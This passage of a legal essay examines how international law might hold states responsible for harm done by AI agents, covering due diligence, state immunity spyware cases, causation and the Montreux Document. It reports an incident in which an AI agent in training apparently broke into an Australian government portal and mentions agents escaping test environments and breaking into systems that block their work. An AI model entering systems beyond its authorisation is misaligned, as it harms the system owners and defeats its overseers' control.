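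Advisory opinions do not bind states, and this one concerns the environment. Its reasoning about omissions would apply equally well to software, but a claimant must first show that states owe each other a comparable duty to regulate software. Penelope Ridings, who leads the Commission's current work on due diligence, raised this issue in a lecture for the LCIL International Law Centre Podcast, asking whether the court's opinion could lead to a general duty not to harm other states or had only described how carefully a state must perform duties it already has.

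### What a claimant has to show

A claimant has to address the state's knowledge and capacity, reasonable measures, and harm. Governments have explained how these elements apply to computers mainly in their published legal positions, which the Cyber Law Toolkit's *Due diligence* collects.

A credible warning gives a state enough knowledge to trigger its duty to act. Most governments that accept the duty also apply it where the state *should* have known. Norway, for example, says a state is more likely to be at fault for missing an operation that uses publicly known, easily detected malware than one that uses a sophisticated new tool. The duty does not require a state to monitor all the traffic on its networks. For dangerous activities, foreseeability takes the place of knowledge. In the climate opinion, the court weighed the probability and severity of harm together, and it agreed with an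 earlier ruling that a state may not disregard "plausible indications of potential risks".

A state has capacity if it could have done something useful. Rich countries with strong institutions must do more than poor ones, and the standard rises as a country develops. A government that lacks the technical means to detect an intrusion may not be at fault for missing it, though Canada notes that even a state with limited capabilities would have to respond once it knew.

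To decide whether a state had taken reasonable measures, the court looked for a working national system of legislation, administrative procedures and enforcement. A law that is never applied is not enough. The state may also have to assess risks and notify other countries. In Austria's view, a state that learns of a hostile cyber operation coming from its territory must at least inform the victim.

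The harm must also reach a minimum level of severity, which varies. In environmental law the threshold is "significant" harm, which the Commission's 2001 commentary describes as more than detectable but not necessarily serious. Governments tend to set a higher threshold in cyberspace. Denmark excludes inconveniences and minor disruptions, and the Czech Republic requires serious adverse consequences, such as interference with hospitals.

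### Whether the duty binds states in cyberspace

In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed that states "should not knowingly allow" others to use their territory for internationally wrongful acts by computer. The group listed this as a voluntary norm of responsible behaviour, and governments have disagreed ever since about whether a binding rule also exists. The UN working group that continued these discussions ended in July 2025 without settling the matter. Global Partners Digital (2025), an organisation that followed the talks, considered international law arguably the most divisive subject discussed.

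| State or body | Is the duty binding? | Knowledge | Harm or act |
|---|---|---|---|
| African Union (2024) | Yes | Knows or should have known | An internationally wrongful act |
| Netherlands (2019) | Yes | Is or should be aware | Sufficiently serious, not necessarily physical |
| Czech Republic (2024) | Yes | Is or should reasonably be aware | Serious adverse consequences |
| Australia (2020) | Uses "should" | Is aware | An internationally wrongful act |
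| New Zealand (2020) | Not yet convinced | Actual knowledge only, if a duty exists | Malicious cyber activity |
| United Kingdom (2021) | No specific rule established | Not stated | Not stated |
| United States (2021) | No general obligation established | Notice of the activity | Harmful activity |

France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Sweden and Switzerland also treat the duty as binding, but Israel does not. Canada says it is still studying the question. The Toolkit counts Australia among the supporters, although Australia's position is worded less strongly than the Dutch one.

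Britain argues that states would not have called the norm non-binding if they had already accepted it as law. Canada replies that agreeing on a voluntary norm doesn't rule out a binding rule on the same subject. That seems right, since governments often restate legal duties in political documents, but it only shows that a binding rule is possible. To show that one exists, supporters also need either state practice specific to cyberspace or an argument that *Corfu Channel* applies there without such practice. The second option is more promising, because states generally accept that existing international law governs what they do with computers, and nothing in the 1949 judgment limits the rule to the sea.

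Israel makes a more substantial objection. It doubts that the duty of due diligence fits cyberspace, which is mostly private and decentralised. The duty developed largely in environmental law, where the state usually controls or at least oversees the harmful activity, as when it regulates a power plant. This is a good argument about a criminal with a laptop, but it is much weaker for a leading AI laboratory, which has a known owner, enormous data centres and a small number of large training runs. A government can find and inspect such a laboratory about as easily as a power plant.

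The United States also accepts more than the label "not binding" suggests. It says it has not found the state practice needed for a general duty, but adds that a state notified of harmful activity from its territory "must take reasonable steps to address such activity". The United States and the Netherlands therefore differ mostly over what a state owes before anyone has warned it.

In the hackers case, a victim state could use this duty to avoid having to prove who employed the operators. It could send China the evidence and ask for an investigation. If China refused, governments that accept the duty would consider the refusal itself a breach. Japan recommends due diligence because a victim can invoke it even when it cannot attribute the operation to any state. China would find a flat refusal awkward to defend, since its own 2021 position is that no state shall knowingly allow its territory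 to be used for cyber activities that undermine national security or interests.

### Extending the duty to AI agents

Talita Dias, who leads international policy at the non-profit Partnership on AI, writes that the duty "arguably" covers AI agents already. In Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, she argues that states must take care when they allow anyone to develop or deploy agents on their territory. On her account, the duty protects companies and individuals abroad as well as governments, and it applies whether an agent malfunctions or someone misuses it. It would therefore cover both the laboratory case and the hackers case.

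Dias also identifies the main weakness of her argument. State responsibility usually arises for foreseeable harm, and agents may act unpredictably. How much this matters depends on whether the state must foresee the specific act or only the kind of harm. Nobody could have predicted that an agent researching medical spending would enter a particular Australian portal by a particular method. But if agents with hacking skills and internet access sometimes break into systems that block their work, a state can foresee that kind of harm and require precautions against it. Similarly, a regulator can require a chemical plant to have working valves without predicting which one will fail.

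*Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) says that sovereignty, attribution and due diligence "depend on identifiable human intent", which may be absent when defensive agents act in milliseconds. This is mistaken about due diligence, which depends on what the state knew or should have foreseen and what it did about it. Canada was responsible for the damage the smelter did to American crops although nobody there intended it, and the climate opinion does not require a government to intend to warm the planet.

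Their concern fits some of the published cyber positions, though. Ireland accepts a duty to prevent harm, but its example is a state that knows of people who *intend* to carry out harmful cyber activities. Australia's wording requires an internationally wrongful act, which a private company ordinarily cannot commit. The Tallinn Manual avoids this problem by covering private operations that have serious adverse consequences for another state. Even so, governments wrote these positions with hackers in mind, and they are a poor fit for an accident during training.

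### The laboratory case as a claim against the United States

Suppose Australia claimed that the United States had failed in its duty by letting OpenAI's agent enter the Medicare statistics portal in June 2026. OpenAI is an American company, so the United States had authority over it wherever the servers were.

Knowledge would be the hardest element to establish. No public evidence suggests that any American official knew of the intrusion when it happened, and OpenAI did not find it until August. Australia would therefore have to argue that the United States should have foreseen this kind of harm. It could cite Anthropic's November 2025 report, which showed that an agent could carry out most of an intrusion, and the 2025 appeal for international limits on AI, in which more than 300 experts and 90 organisations expressed particular concern about agents. The United States would reply that humans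 had chosen the targets in Anthropic's case, and that OpenAI's agents did not attack Hugging Face until July. By June 2026, specialists had warned that an agent might break into a government system during its own training, but there was little public experience to support the warning. The defence is therefore reasonable for June 2026, but it would be weak for a similar incident today.

California officials may have known more than the public did. SB 53, a California law on developers of the most capable AI models, has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to send the state's emergency services office confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. If a summary had described agents getting out of test environments, the United States would count as having known this, because a state government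 is an organ of the country under Article 4.

Capacity is easy to establish. The United States has more money and expertise in AI than any other country, so a tribunal would expect more of it. The government could have regulated the training beforehand, even though nobody in government could have stopped an intrusion that apparently took about an hour in the middle of a training run. The United States could not excuse itself by saying it had left regulation to its states, because a country cannot rely on its internal arrangements to justify a breach.

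The United States could cite existing laws as some evidence that it had taken reasonable measures to prevent the harm. Hacking was already a federal crime. California's SB 53 required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, and not to punish employees who raise certain safety concerns. California can seek penalties of up to a million dollars for each violation.

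But SB 53 deals with catastrophic risks, which it defines by reference to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than a billion dollars of damage. Its "critical safety incidents" involve death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes such a risk materially greater. An agent quietly reading program files on a foreign government's server probably fits neither definition. The law did not require OpenAI to keep agents in training off the open internet, or to check regularly where they had been.

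New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and requires large developers to register with the state. Its definitions largely follow California's, so it would do little more than California's law about an intrusion of this kind. Australia could therefore argue that American law regulated the most extreme dangers but left a more ordinary and more likely one to the companies. It could add that in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, which would be hard to reconcile with a claim of vigilance. The United States would answer that no settled international standard for training agents existed in June 2026, and that a state is not careless for failing to adopt rules that almost nobody had.

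Harm is the other serious obstacle, since the agent apparently deleted nothing and reached no personal records. Under the Danish or Dutch position, the incident would probably fall below the threshold. Australia might rely on the climate opinion, in which the court said that the duty of prevention arises from a *risk* of significant harm, before any harm occurs. Here, the agent might have deleted the data or reached a more sensitive system. However, in *Bosnian Genocide*, the court held that a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only if the event takes place. Australia's better argument would be that the United States failed to require a risk assessment, because the court in the climate opinion treated procedural duties as separate obligations that a state can breach.

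On the evidence now public, the claim over the June intrusion would probably fail on both the knowledge and harm requirements, even if the tribunal accepted that states have a binding duty in cyberspace.

OpenAI's delay in telling Australia does not change this by itself. The company waited until September to report what it had found around 11 August, but that was a private company's omission. It would also be an American omission if US officials learned of the intrusion in August and kept quiet, but no public evidence shows that they did. The delay matters more because it points to a gap in the law. A weakness in a government server stayed open for a month after OpenAI knew of it, and American law apparently did not oblige the company to tell anyone. Even if the intrusion had been a reportable incident, with a deadline in mid-August under New York's 72-hour limit and in late August under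 California's 15-day limit, both laws send the report to state officials and neither requires anyone to warn the foreign victim. If American authorities leave that gap open and a later victim suffers serious harm because a warning came late, they will find it difficult to argue that they had no reason to act.

### Is the duty too vague to breach?

A government accused of carelessness may object that "reasonable" and "appropriate" are too vague for it to know in advance what it must do. No treaty specifies how to isolate an agent during training, how often to audit a laboratory or how quickly to report an escape. On this view, a tribunal that found a breach would be inventing a rule and applying it retroactively.

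The court dealt with a similar complaint in the climate opinion. It accepted that applying the standard "may be a complex operation", because its content varies and changes over time, but it considered the elements specific enough to guide states. It also said that whether a state has met the standard is an objective matter, so a government cannot settle the question by saying it did its best. National courts decide whether drivers and surgeons were careless in much the same way, though they have far more decided cases to draw on.

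Some breaches are clear under any reading of the standard. In an example Austria gives, a state knows that a criminal group on its territory is attacking others, receives notice from a victim whose foreign ministry has lost access to its files, and refuses to investigate. That state could not defend itself by arguing that the standard is vague. That argument is stronger against a claim that a state should have regulated an industry more strictly, which is the kind of claim Australia would have to make about OpenAI. The standard should become clearer as governments adopt rules for laboratories, because the court allows tribunals to consult non-binding standards too. But governments may then hesitate to endorse even voluntary standards, for fear that a claimant will quote them later.

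The International Law Commission has begun to address the problem but has not yet produced any rules. It added due diligence to its programme in May 2025 and appointed Ridings as special rapporteur, the member who prepares the drafts. Her first report surveys the concept's history and the questions ahead. She introduced it on 29 June 2026 and summed up the debate on 7 July, according to the Commission's *Daily Bulletin* (2026). The Commission adopted a chapter on the topic for its annual report three weeks later, but the bulletin records no draft text.

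Oyarzábal (2026), a member of the Commission, warned in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence* against treating environmental law as a template for other fields. He recalled that a study group of the International Law Association, a private body of lawyers, had given up on the subject because it could not find a workable method. He asked the Commission to examine more closely what a state "ought to have known", and suggested that better technology raises the level of knowledge a tribunal can expect. He also wanted the result to give states clear guidance while keeping the flexibility that has let the concept survive since the nineteenth century. It is too early to say whether the Commission will describe due diligence as a duty in its own right or only as a standard attached to other duties. If it is only a standard, a claimant in a case about AI will still need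 to identify a separate duty to which it applies.

### Supplying an agent to another state

A state may also be responsible for helping another state do harm. Suppose one government gives an ally's intelligence service an agent that is good at breaking into networks, and the ally uses it against a third country's tax office. The intrusion is the ally's act, but the supplier may answer for its help under Article 16 of the Articles on State Responsibility, which covers aid or assistance in another state's internationally wrongful act. Article 16 applies only if the supplier knows the circumstances of the act and the act would also be wrongful if the supplier committed it.

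The Commission's commentary narrows this further by requiring that the supplier give the help with a view to facilitating the wrongful act and that the help contribute significantly to it. Some lawyers think the first condition demands too much, because Article 16 itself mentions only knowledge and a government seldom records its purpose. On either reading, the supplier would not be responsible for just selling an ally a general coding agent, but it almost certainly would be if it adapted the agent to the tax office's software after the ally had explained its plan.

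In *Bosnian Genocide* the court distinguished this kind of complicity from a failure to prevent. Complicity requires a positive act and knowledge of what the other party is doing, whereas a state can fail to prevent a crime by doing nothing despite a serious risk. Oyarzábal wants the Commission to clarify how due diligence relates to Article 16, particularly for arms transfers. That relationship matters more with AI agents because the supply often continues after delivery. A government that sells a missile may never learn where it lands. If it runs an agent for an ally on its own servers, it may hold a log of every target, and continuing the service after reading that log is a positive act done with knowledge.

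Article 16 applies only when the recipient of the aid is a state. If a government supplies an agent to a private gang, the claimant has to show that the gang acted on the government's instructions or under its control, or else argue that the government failed to exercise due diligence. Article 16 also does not cover aid from private suppliers. When the operators in the hackers case used Claude, Anthropic's service did not count as aid from the United States.

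### Paying for harm without a breach

All these routes require someone to have broken a rule. States can also agree to pay for harm when nobody has broken one. The climate opinion does not address this kind of liability, because the court declined to consider injuries from acts that international law does not prohibit. The court also observed that states have not accepted that the "polluter pays" principle applies directly between them unless a treaty provides for it. Liability without wrongdoing therefore nearly always needs a treaty.

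The clearest model is the 1972 space liability convention, which Canada invoked over the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954. Under the convention, a launching state is liable without fault for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight, but liability for damage to another object in space requires fault. Launching states include the state whose territory or facility was used for the launch, so a country may have to pay for damage caused by a private company's satellite. The victim's state does not have to attribute the company's conduct to anyone.

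Under a similar treaty for AI agents, Australia would not have needed to show what American officials knew in June 2026. But it might still have recovered little. The space convention covers death, injury, impaired health and damage to property, and the Medicare intrusion did not obviously cause any of these. An AI treaty would need its own definition of damage, perhaps including the cost of investigating an intrusion and rebuilding a system.

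In 2016 the American legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed liability of this kind for war. She argued that an autonomous weapon's actions might seriously violate the law of war even if no human had the intent or recklessness that a war crime requires. States should then pay for such "war torts" whether or not a commander is guilty, much as a company pays for harm from a dangerous product. This would give armies a financial reason to test their weapons, and it would compensate victims who get nothing from criminal trials. Critics can answer that a rich state might treat the payments as a routine expense, though that is also true of the voluntary payments armies make now. Her proposal would not help with the laboratory case, which does not involve armed conflict.

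Space law is also easier to apply because a satellite has a known launch site and usually an entry in a register. A company in California may train an AI agent that a firm in Singapore rents and runs on servers in Ireland, and a treaty would have to specify which of the three countries pays. The space convention makes states that launch an object together jointly and severally liable, so the victim can recover the full amount from any of them and the states can then divide the bill. An AI treaty could copy this rule, but the United States and China, which host most of the leading laboratories, would bear much of the cost and could decline to join.

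## Bringing a claim against the responsible state

A state that is responsible for an AI agent's break-in must stop the conduct if it is still going on (cessation) and make full reparation. It might have to repair a corrupted shipping schedule and pay for the delays, or formally admit an intrusion that damaged nothing. The Articles on State Responsibility don't provide for punitive damages.

The injured state may demand that the responsible state end the breach and make reparation. If the obligation protects the international community as a whole, as the ban on genocide does, other states may also demand that the breach end. The person whose records the agent copied has no claim under the Articles. They must persuade their government to act or find a court that will hear their case.

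### Negotiation, countermeasures and the International Court

New Zealand received compensation for the sinking of the *Rainbow Warrior* because it and France agreed in 1986 to let the UN Secretary-General settle the dispute. Many claims between states end in a similar agreement.

An injured state can apply pressure while it negotiates. It may always take unfriendly but lawful steps, such as expelling diplomats. It may also take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts such as suspending a trade concession or disrupting the server from which an intrusion comes. The International Law Commission allows countermeasures only to make the responsible state meet its obligations, not to punish it. The injured state must first call on the other to comply. It may not use force, and its measures must be proportionate to the injury. In 1997 the International Court of Justice ruled that Czechoslovakia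 had responded disproportionately when it diverted most of the Danube after Hungary abandoned a joint dam project.

If an agent spent an hour in a server in June and the victim found out in August, the intrusion is already over, and the victim can use countermeasures only to press for reparation. The victim also takes a risk, because a countermeasure against the wrong government is itself a wrongful act. States disagree about whether allies may take countermeasures on a victim's behalf. In 2019, Estonia argued that they may, while France argued that they may not.

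The International Court of Justice could settle such a dispute, but only if both states have consented to its jurisdiction. They can consent for a single case, through a treaty that sends disputes under it to the court, or by a standing declaration. About 75 states, including Australia, have made such a declaration, many with exceptions. The United States withdrew its declaration in 1985, during Nicaragua's case against it, and China has none. Australia therefore could not take the United States to the court over the Medicare intrusion unless Washington agreed or a treaty covered the dispute, and no treaty obviously does. A victim of the hackers would have the same problem with China.

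Even a state that wins its case may receive no money. In 1986 the court held that the United States owed Nicaragua reparation. The United States had already stopped taking part in the case, and it later vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. After a change of government, Nicaragua dropped the case in 1991, before the judges had fixed an amount.

### Claiming on behalf of a national

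If the agent injured a company or a private person, their state can take up the claim through diplomatic protection. The *Draft Articles on Diplomatic Protection* (2006) define this as invoking another state's responsibility, by diplomacy or other peaceful means, for an injury to a national. The state has a right to do this but no duty. It may forgo the claim to preserve good relations, or trade it for something else.

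The victim must usually have exhausted local remedies first, which means trying the courts and administrative bodies of the state alleged to be responsible. This gives that state a chance to remedy the harm itself. A United Nations draft of 2003 limits these remedies to those open to the victim "as of right", so the victim does not have to ask a minister for a discretionary favour. The rule does not apply when a state claims mainly for an injury to itself, so Services Australia would not have to go to an American court before Australia made a claim. If a foreign ministry's agent entered a private manufacturer's server, the manufacturer would normally have to go to the courts of that ministry's state first.

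Victims need not exhaust local remedies if they had no relevant connection with the responsible state when the injury happened. The Commission was thinking of people harmed by cross-border pollution or a falling satellite, who never chose to have anything to do with the state that harmed them. Most victims of an AI agent that does harm abroad would be in the same position. Victims are also exempt where the local courts offer no reasonable possibility of redress.

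Diplomatic protection helps dissidents much less. Moosa Mohammed, a Bahraini activist with refugee status in Britain, alleges that Bahrain began spying on his computer in 2011, a year before it revoked his citizenship. Under the 2006 articles, a state may protect refugees who live in its territory, but not against their state of nationality. Britain could complain about an intrusion into its territory but could not easily claim for the harm to Mohammed.

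### Suing a foreign state at home

Mohammed and another activist, Saeed Shehabi, sued Bahrain in London instead. Anyone who sues a foreign state has to overcome state immunity, the rule that one state's courts may not judge another state. Most countries now deny immunity in commercial disputes, such as those over an unpaid bill, but keep it for sovereign acts, which plainly include spying.

Immunity prevents a particular court from judging a state's conduct, but it does not make that conduct lawful. In 2012 the International Court of Justice upheld Germany's immunity in Italian courts for wartime massacres and forced labour, although Germany did not deny the crimes. The court rejected Italy's argument that immunity should not apply because the victims had no other means of redress.

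Many countries make an exception to state immunity for torts, or civil wrongs, committed on their own territory. Legislators were mainly thinking of road accidents, but the exception also covers more serious acts. American courts used it to hear claims over the car bomb that Chilean agents allegedly planted in Washington in 1976, and over the murder of a man in California by gunmen allegedly working for a Taiwanese admiral. The killers in both cases were on American soil, whereas a government that uses spyware or an AI agent does not have to send anyone.

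### Where a remote intrusion takes place

The federal appeals court in Washington considered this problem in a suit by an Ethiopian-born American in Maryland, who used the name Kidane. He had opened an email attachment that allegedly installed FinSpy, a surveillance program sold only to governments. It recorded what he and his family did on the computer and communicated with a server in Ethiopia. The American statute lifts a foreign state's immunity for injury or property loss "occurring in the United States" that results from its tortious act. Judge Henderson (2017), in *John Doe v. The Federal Democratic Republic of Ethiopia*, held that the entire tort must occur in the United States, including the act that causes the injury. Kidane and his computer were in Maryland, but the intent to spy, the programming and the sending of the program were all abroad, so Ethiopia was immune.

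Lawfare notes that intent was central to this reasoning, because both of Kidane's claims required it. Even so, the result might be the same for an agent that strays into a computer nobody meant it to enter. The victim would have to plead negligence, and officials in another country would have made the negligent decision to release the agent.

An English case over the same program had the opposite result. Shehabi and Mohammed allege that Bahrain used FinSpy from about September 2011 to copy their files, intercept their messages and switch on their cameras and microphones. They learned of it in 2014 and say the discovery caused them psychiatric injury. Section 5 of the State Immunity Act 1978 lifts immunity for death, personal injury and damage to tangible property "caused by an act or omission in the United Kingdom". The High Court and the Court of Appeal allowed the case to proceed, and on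 27 July 2026 the Supreme Court agreed by three votes to two. It decided only immunity, on assumed facts, so the claimants still have to prove their allegations, which Bahrain denies.

Lloyd-Jones, Hamblen and Simler (2026), in *The Kingdom of Bahrain (Appellant) v Shehabi and another (Respondents)*, held that one causative act in the United Kingdom is enough, even if other acts took place abroad. Installing the spyware, running it and activating the microphones were all done on computers in England. In their view an act can be done by "mechanical, electrical or other automated or remote means", and the person responsible need not be in the country. Otherwise a state would be immune if its official, working from abroad, flew drones into the path of airliners at Heathrow or shut down hospital computers so that patients died.

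Lord Leggatt, one of the two dissenters, thought this confused an act with its effects. If someone on the Scottish bank of the Tweed shoots a person on the English bank, he wrote, the shooting takes place in Scotland. By the same reasoning, Bahrain's operators acted only in Bahrain. He also relied on the 1972 European Convention on State Immunity, which Britain passed the Act to join. The convention's exception applies only if the person who caused the injury was in the country at the time.

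Leggatt's test is easier to apply, and the majority did not say clearly where an act ends and its effects begin. But his test makes immunity depend on where the operator is, even when the harm and the machinery that caused it are the same. He accepted that the majority's examples were good ones and that a convention negotiated today might differ, but he objected that nobody in 1978 could have had such cases in mind.

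Precedent explains the difference from Kidane's case better than the statutes' wording does. American judges had required the entire tort to occur in the United States since at least 1984, relying partly on the statute's legislative history, and English law has no such doctrine. The majority explained the difference partly by wording, since the American statute refers to "the" tortious act and the British one to "an" act, but on its face the American text requires only the *injury* to occur in the United States. The two courts also differed on what counts as an act. Henderson looked to where people formed the intent and sent the program, whereas Lloyd-Jones and colleagues also counted what the program did on the victims' machines.

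The English approach suits AI agents better because an official may do little more than type a goal while the agent does the rest on someone else's server. Lloyd-Jones and colleagues wrote that the word "act" in section 5 covers both human and non-human agency. But they were deciding where an act takes place, and they still required it to be attributable to the foreign state. A ministry could therefore lose on immunity and still argue that the break-in was not its act.

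Judges of Britain's highest court also described hacking a computer in Britain from abroad as an interference with British sovereignty and, if proved, a breach of international law. Other states may now quote them against the British government, which denies that any specific rule of sovereignty forbids such operations.

### Victims with no forum, and judgments nobody pays

The Blavatnik School of Government, whose professor Philippa Webb represented the claimants, says courts in countries with similar statutes, including Australia, are likely to examine the ruling closely. Even if they follow it, the exception is narrow, because section 5 covers injury to people and damage to objects but not purely financial loss. Leggatt pointed out that a state can lose its immunity for hacking that makes one person ill but keep it for hacking that causes massive financial damage.

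Suppose a foreign ministry admits that its agent entered a British manufacturer's server and copied the company's designs. Attribution is not in dispute, but the manufacturer may still have no effective forum, meaning a court that can hear its claim and grant a remedy. The English courts cannot help because the company has lost money and secrets rather than tangible property. The International Court of Justice hears claims only from states, and the British government may be unwilling or unable to bring one. The remaining option is the courts of the ministry's own country, which may not be independent or willing to help.

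A victim can sometimes go to the European Court of Human Rights instead, but only if the responsible state is a party to the European Convention on Human Rights. The United States and China are not. In 2023 the Court let two people living outside Britain complain about British interception of their messages, because the messages were intercepted and searched in Britain. It did not have to decide whether people abroad can also complain when a state enters a computer outside its own territory.

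Victims who win may still have to pursue the state for payment. In January 2026, Saini (2026) ruled in *Ghanem Al-Masarir v Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* for a Saudi satirist living in London. Saudi Arabia had infected his phones with Pegasus, another spyware program, and was also responsible for a physical attack on him. Lawfare calls this the first successful substantive judgment in Britain against a foreign state for using spyware on a civil society figure. LBC reported damages of just over £3 million, mostly for lost future earnings.

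Saudi Arabia had stopped taking part in the case by the end of 2023 and had ignored orders to pay £330,000 towards Al-Masarir's costs. Saini thought Al-Masarir would probably have to enforce the judgment outside England and Wales. That will be difficult, because a state's property has its own immunity. In England a creditor can generally seize only property the state uses for commerce, which rules out its embassy.

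### How much the state owes

A claimant who finds a forum must still show that the breach caused each loss. Under Article 31 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a state owes reparation for the injury its wrongful act caused. Nuno Marques, who researches law and cybersecurity at Leeds Beckett University, separates factual from legal causation. Factual causation usually depends on whether the harm would have happened without the state's conduct. Legal causation depends on whether the connection is direct and foreseeable enough to justify holding the state responsible.

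The International Court of Justice requires a "sufficiently direct and certain" causal link between the wrongful act and the injury. In 2022 it awarded the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million for Uganda's military activities on its territory, out of more than $11 billion claimed. The court awarded nothing for damage to the Congolese economy as a whole, because Congo had not shown such a link.

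An agent's independence seldom weakens the case for factual causation, because the agent would not have entered the system if officials had not set it to work. Showing that nothing else would have done the same damage is harder. A server that one agent could enter was probably open to others, and criminals may have been in the system at the same time. The agent's logs might show what caused the damage, but the accused ministry is likely to hold them.

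Unforeseen steps matter more for legal causation, and how much depends on the basis of attribution. If a tribunal treats the agent's own conduct as the state's, a surprising step is part of the wrongful act, and the tribunal has to consider only what followed from that act. If it attributes only the officials' decision to deploy the agent, every step the agent took lies between that decision and the harm, and the state can argue that some were too unusual to foresee.

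Marques would largely reject that argument. He reasons that a state which releases an AI system into connected networks knows that unintended interactions are possible, so it should answer for harm that results from poor testing or supervision. The state also could not easily blame outsiders who manipulated the system by well-documented methods, such as corrupting its training data. Only highly sophisticated or unprecedented interference might break the chain of causation. Marques is writing mainly about the use of force, but his reasoning also applies to reparation, at least for damage the agent does directly. It is less useful for losses that follow indirectly from that damage.

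Another contributing cause does not necessarily reduce the compensation a state owes. The International Court of Justice awarded Britain its full claim against Albania for the mine damage in the Corfu Channel, although it did not find that Albania had laid the mines. A victim's own negligence can reduce the sum, for instance if a port authority ignored warnings about the security flaw the agent used to enter its systems.

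Suppose a transport ministry's agent enters a neighbour's port server, copies a timetable and leaves. The port takes the server offline for an afternoon to check it, at a cost of €40,000. Staff work from a paper list, a clerk misreads it, and a crate of machine parts goes to the wrong continent. The factory waiting for the parts misses a deadline, and its customer cancels a contract worth €30 million. None of this would have happened without the agent, but the larger loss also depended on the clerk's mistake and the customer's decision. If a tribunal found that the agent's entry violated the neighbour's sovereignty, it would probably award the €40,000 and nothing for the contract. The factory's claim would be much stronger if the agent had corrupted the list itself, because a corrupted shipping list can be expected to send crates to the wrong place.

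## The Montreux Document and its division of duties among states

A government may hire a security company based in a second country to work in a third. The Montreux Document of 2008 sets out each government's duties when such companies work in a war. It is a useful model for AI agents, because an agent can also work for one government, belong to a company in another country and do harm in a third.

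### A restatement of existing law

Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, began the project in early 2006. Many people then believed that no law governed private contractors in war zones. The project became more urgent in September 2007, when guards from the American company Blackwater shot Iraqi civilians in Baghdad's Nisour Square. A year later, 17 states, including the United States, Britain, China, Australia, Iraq and Afghanistan, agreed on a text by consensus in the Swiss town of Montreux.

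*The Montreux Document* (ICRC edition, 2009) contains 27 statements of existing law in Part One and 73 good practices in Part Two. The Document is not legally binding, but the obligations in Part One already bind states through the Geneva Conventions, human rights treaties and customary law. The preface rules out any reading that adds to or reduces those obligations. The good practices are only recommendations.

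A government joins the Montreux Document by sending Switzerland a short diplomatic note, for which DCAF, a Geneva centre that works on the governance of armies and police, supplies a template. Companies and charities cannot join, because the document was meant to remind states of their own responsibility. Fifty-one states had joined when *Commentary on Part I of the Montreux Document* (2015) appeared. The Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA) now lists 61 states and three international organisations on its web page *The Montreux Document*.

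The Document defines private military and security companies by the services they provide, "irrespective of how they describe themselves". Its examples of these services include armed guarding, detention, training local forces, and maintaining and operating weapons systems. A software firm that operates a weapons system for an army would therefore count, but a laboratory that trains a model for its own purposes would not.

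### What each state owes

The contracting state hires the company, and the territorial state is where the company operates. The home state is where the company is registered or incorporated, or where it has its main management if that is a different country. A company therefore can't choose a lenient home state just by registering there.

Part One gives all three states much the same duties. Each must do what is within its power to ensure that the companies respect the law of war. Each must also protect human rights, which can mean investigating misconduct and giving victims a remedy. The states must criminalize grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions, such as the wilful killing of a civilian, and either try the suspects or hand them over to a state or tribunal that will. Similar duties apply to other international crimes, such as torture. States with no connection to the company also have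 a version of these duties.

The contracting state has more extensive duties than the territorial and home states. It keeps its own obligations when it outsources work, and it may not outsource tasks that the law of war reserves for public authorities, such as command of a prisoner-of-war camp. It must also ensure that the company's staff know their obligations and are trained to meet them, whereas territorial and home states only have to spread knowledge of the Geneva Conventions among the companies. The ICRC explains that a contracting state is particularly well placed to influence a company because it selects the company and writes the contract. A territorial state has legal authority over everyone in the country, but during a war it may have lost control of the area where the company's staff work.

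### When the contracting state answers for the company

Under Statement 7, hiring a company does not in itself make the contracting state responsible for what the company does. The state is responsible for violations that are attributable to it, and the statement lists four situations in which they are:

- The state has incorporated the company's staff into its regular armed forces.
- The staff belong to organised armed forces or groups under a command responsible to the state.
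- The state has empowered them to exercise governmental authority, and they are acting in that capacity.
- They are acting on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control.

The Montreux Document's list of grounds for attribution applies Articles 4, 5 and 8 of the Articles on State Responsibility to contractors. The words "in particular" introduce the list, so other grounds remain available.

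The Montreux Document explains two terms in brackets, and both explanations could matter in a case about an AI agent. The first describes governmental authority as formal authorisation "by law or regulation" and does not mention contracts. If a contractor's AI agent broke into a foreign police database, the border agency that hired the contractor might cite these words to argue that a contract alone does not confer public power. The argument is weak, because the preface says the Document does not limit existing obligations, and the ICRC's comments treat a state as responsible when it "contracts a company" to perform such functions. The second explanation equates control with the "actual exercise of effective control". The United States and China both accepted that wording, which makes it harder to argue that states have moved to a looser test.

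If a violation is attributable to the contracting state, Statement 8 requires that state to provide reparation. No matching statement covers territorial or home states, so a victim would have to show under the general law that one of them had failed in its own duty.

Part One also covers the companies and their staff. Companies must respect the law of war and human rights law only so far as national law imposes those rules on them. The law of war binds their employees directly, whatever their status, and a court can try them for war crimes. Under Statement 27, officials and company managers can also be liable for international crimes committed by staff under their effective authority and control, if they failed to control those staff properly. A contract alone does not create this liability. According to the ICRC, a military commander answers for crimes he should have known about, whereas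 a civilian manager must have known of them or consciously disregarded information about them.

### From choosing a company to prosecuting its staff

The good practices for contracting states follow the stages of a contract. A government first decides which services it will not outsource, considering whether the work could draw the company's staff into the fighting. It then checks the company's past conduct, references, ownership, training and ability to pay for harm it causes, and should not choose on price alone.

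The contract should require respect for the law and hold subcontractors to the same standard. It can also require reparation for people harmed by the company's misconduct. Officials on site should have the authority to oversee the work, and the government should be able to remove individual employees. If something goes wrong, the government can fine the company, end the contract or exclude the company from future ones.

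The practices on prosecution are more cautious. Contracting states should give their courts jurisdiction over crimes by contractors, but they need only consider extending it to serious crimes committed abroad and making the company itself criminally liable.

Territorial states should require companies to have a licence. They can demand a bond, which the company forfeits for misconduct, and limit the number of guards and weapons. They should tell local people how to complain. Under Good Practice 54, however, home states should only "consider establishing" a system for authorising services abroad. This is the weakest part of the scheme, and it matters a great deal for AI because few countries are home to leading developers.

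### The code of conduct for companies

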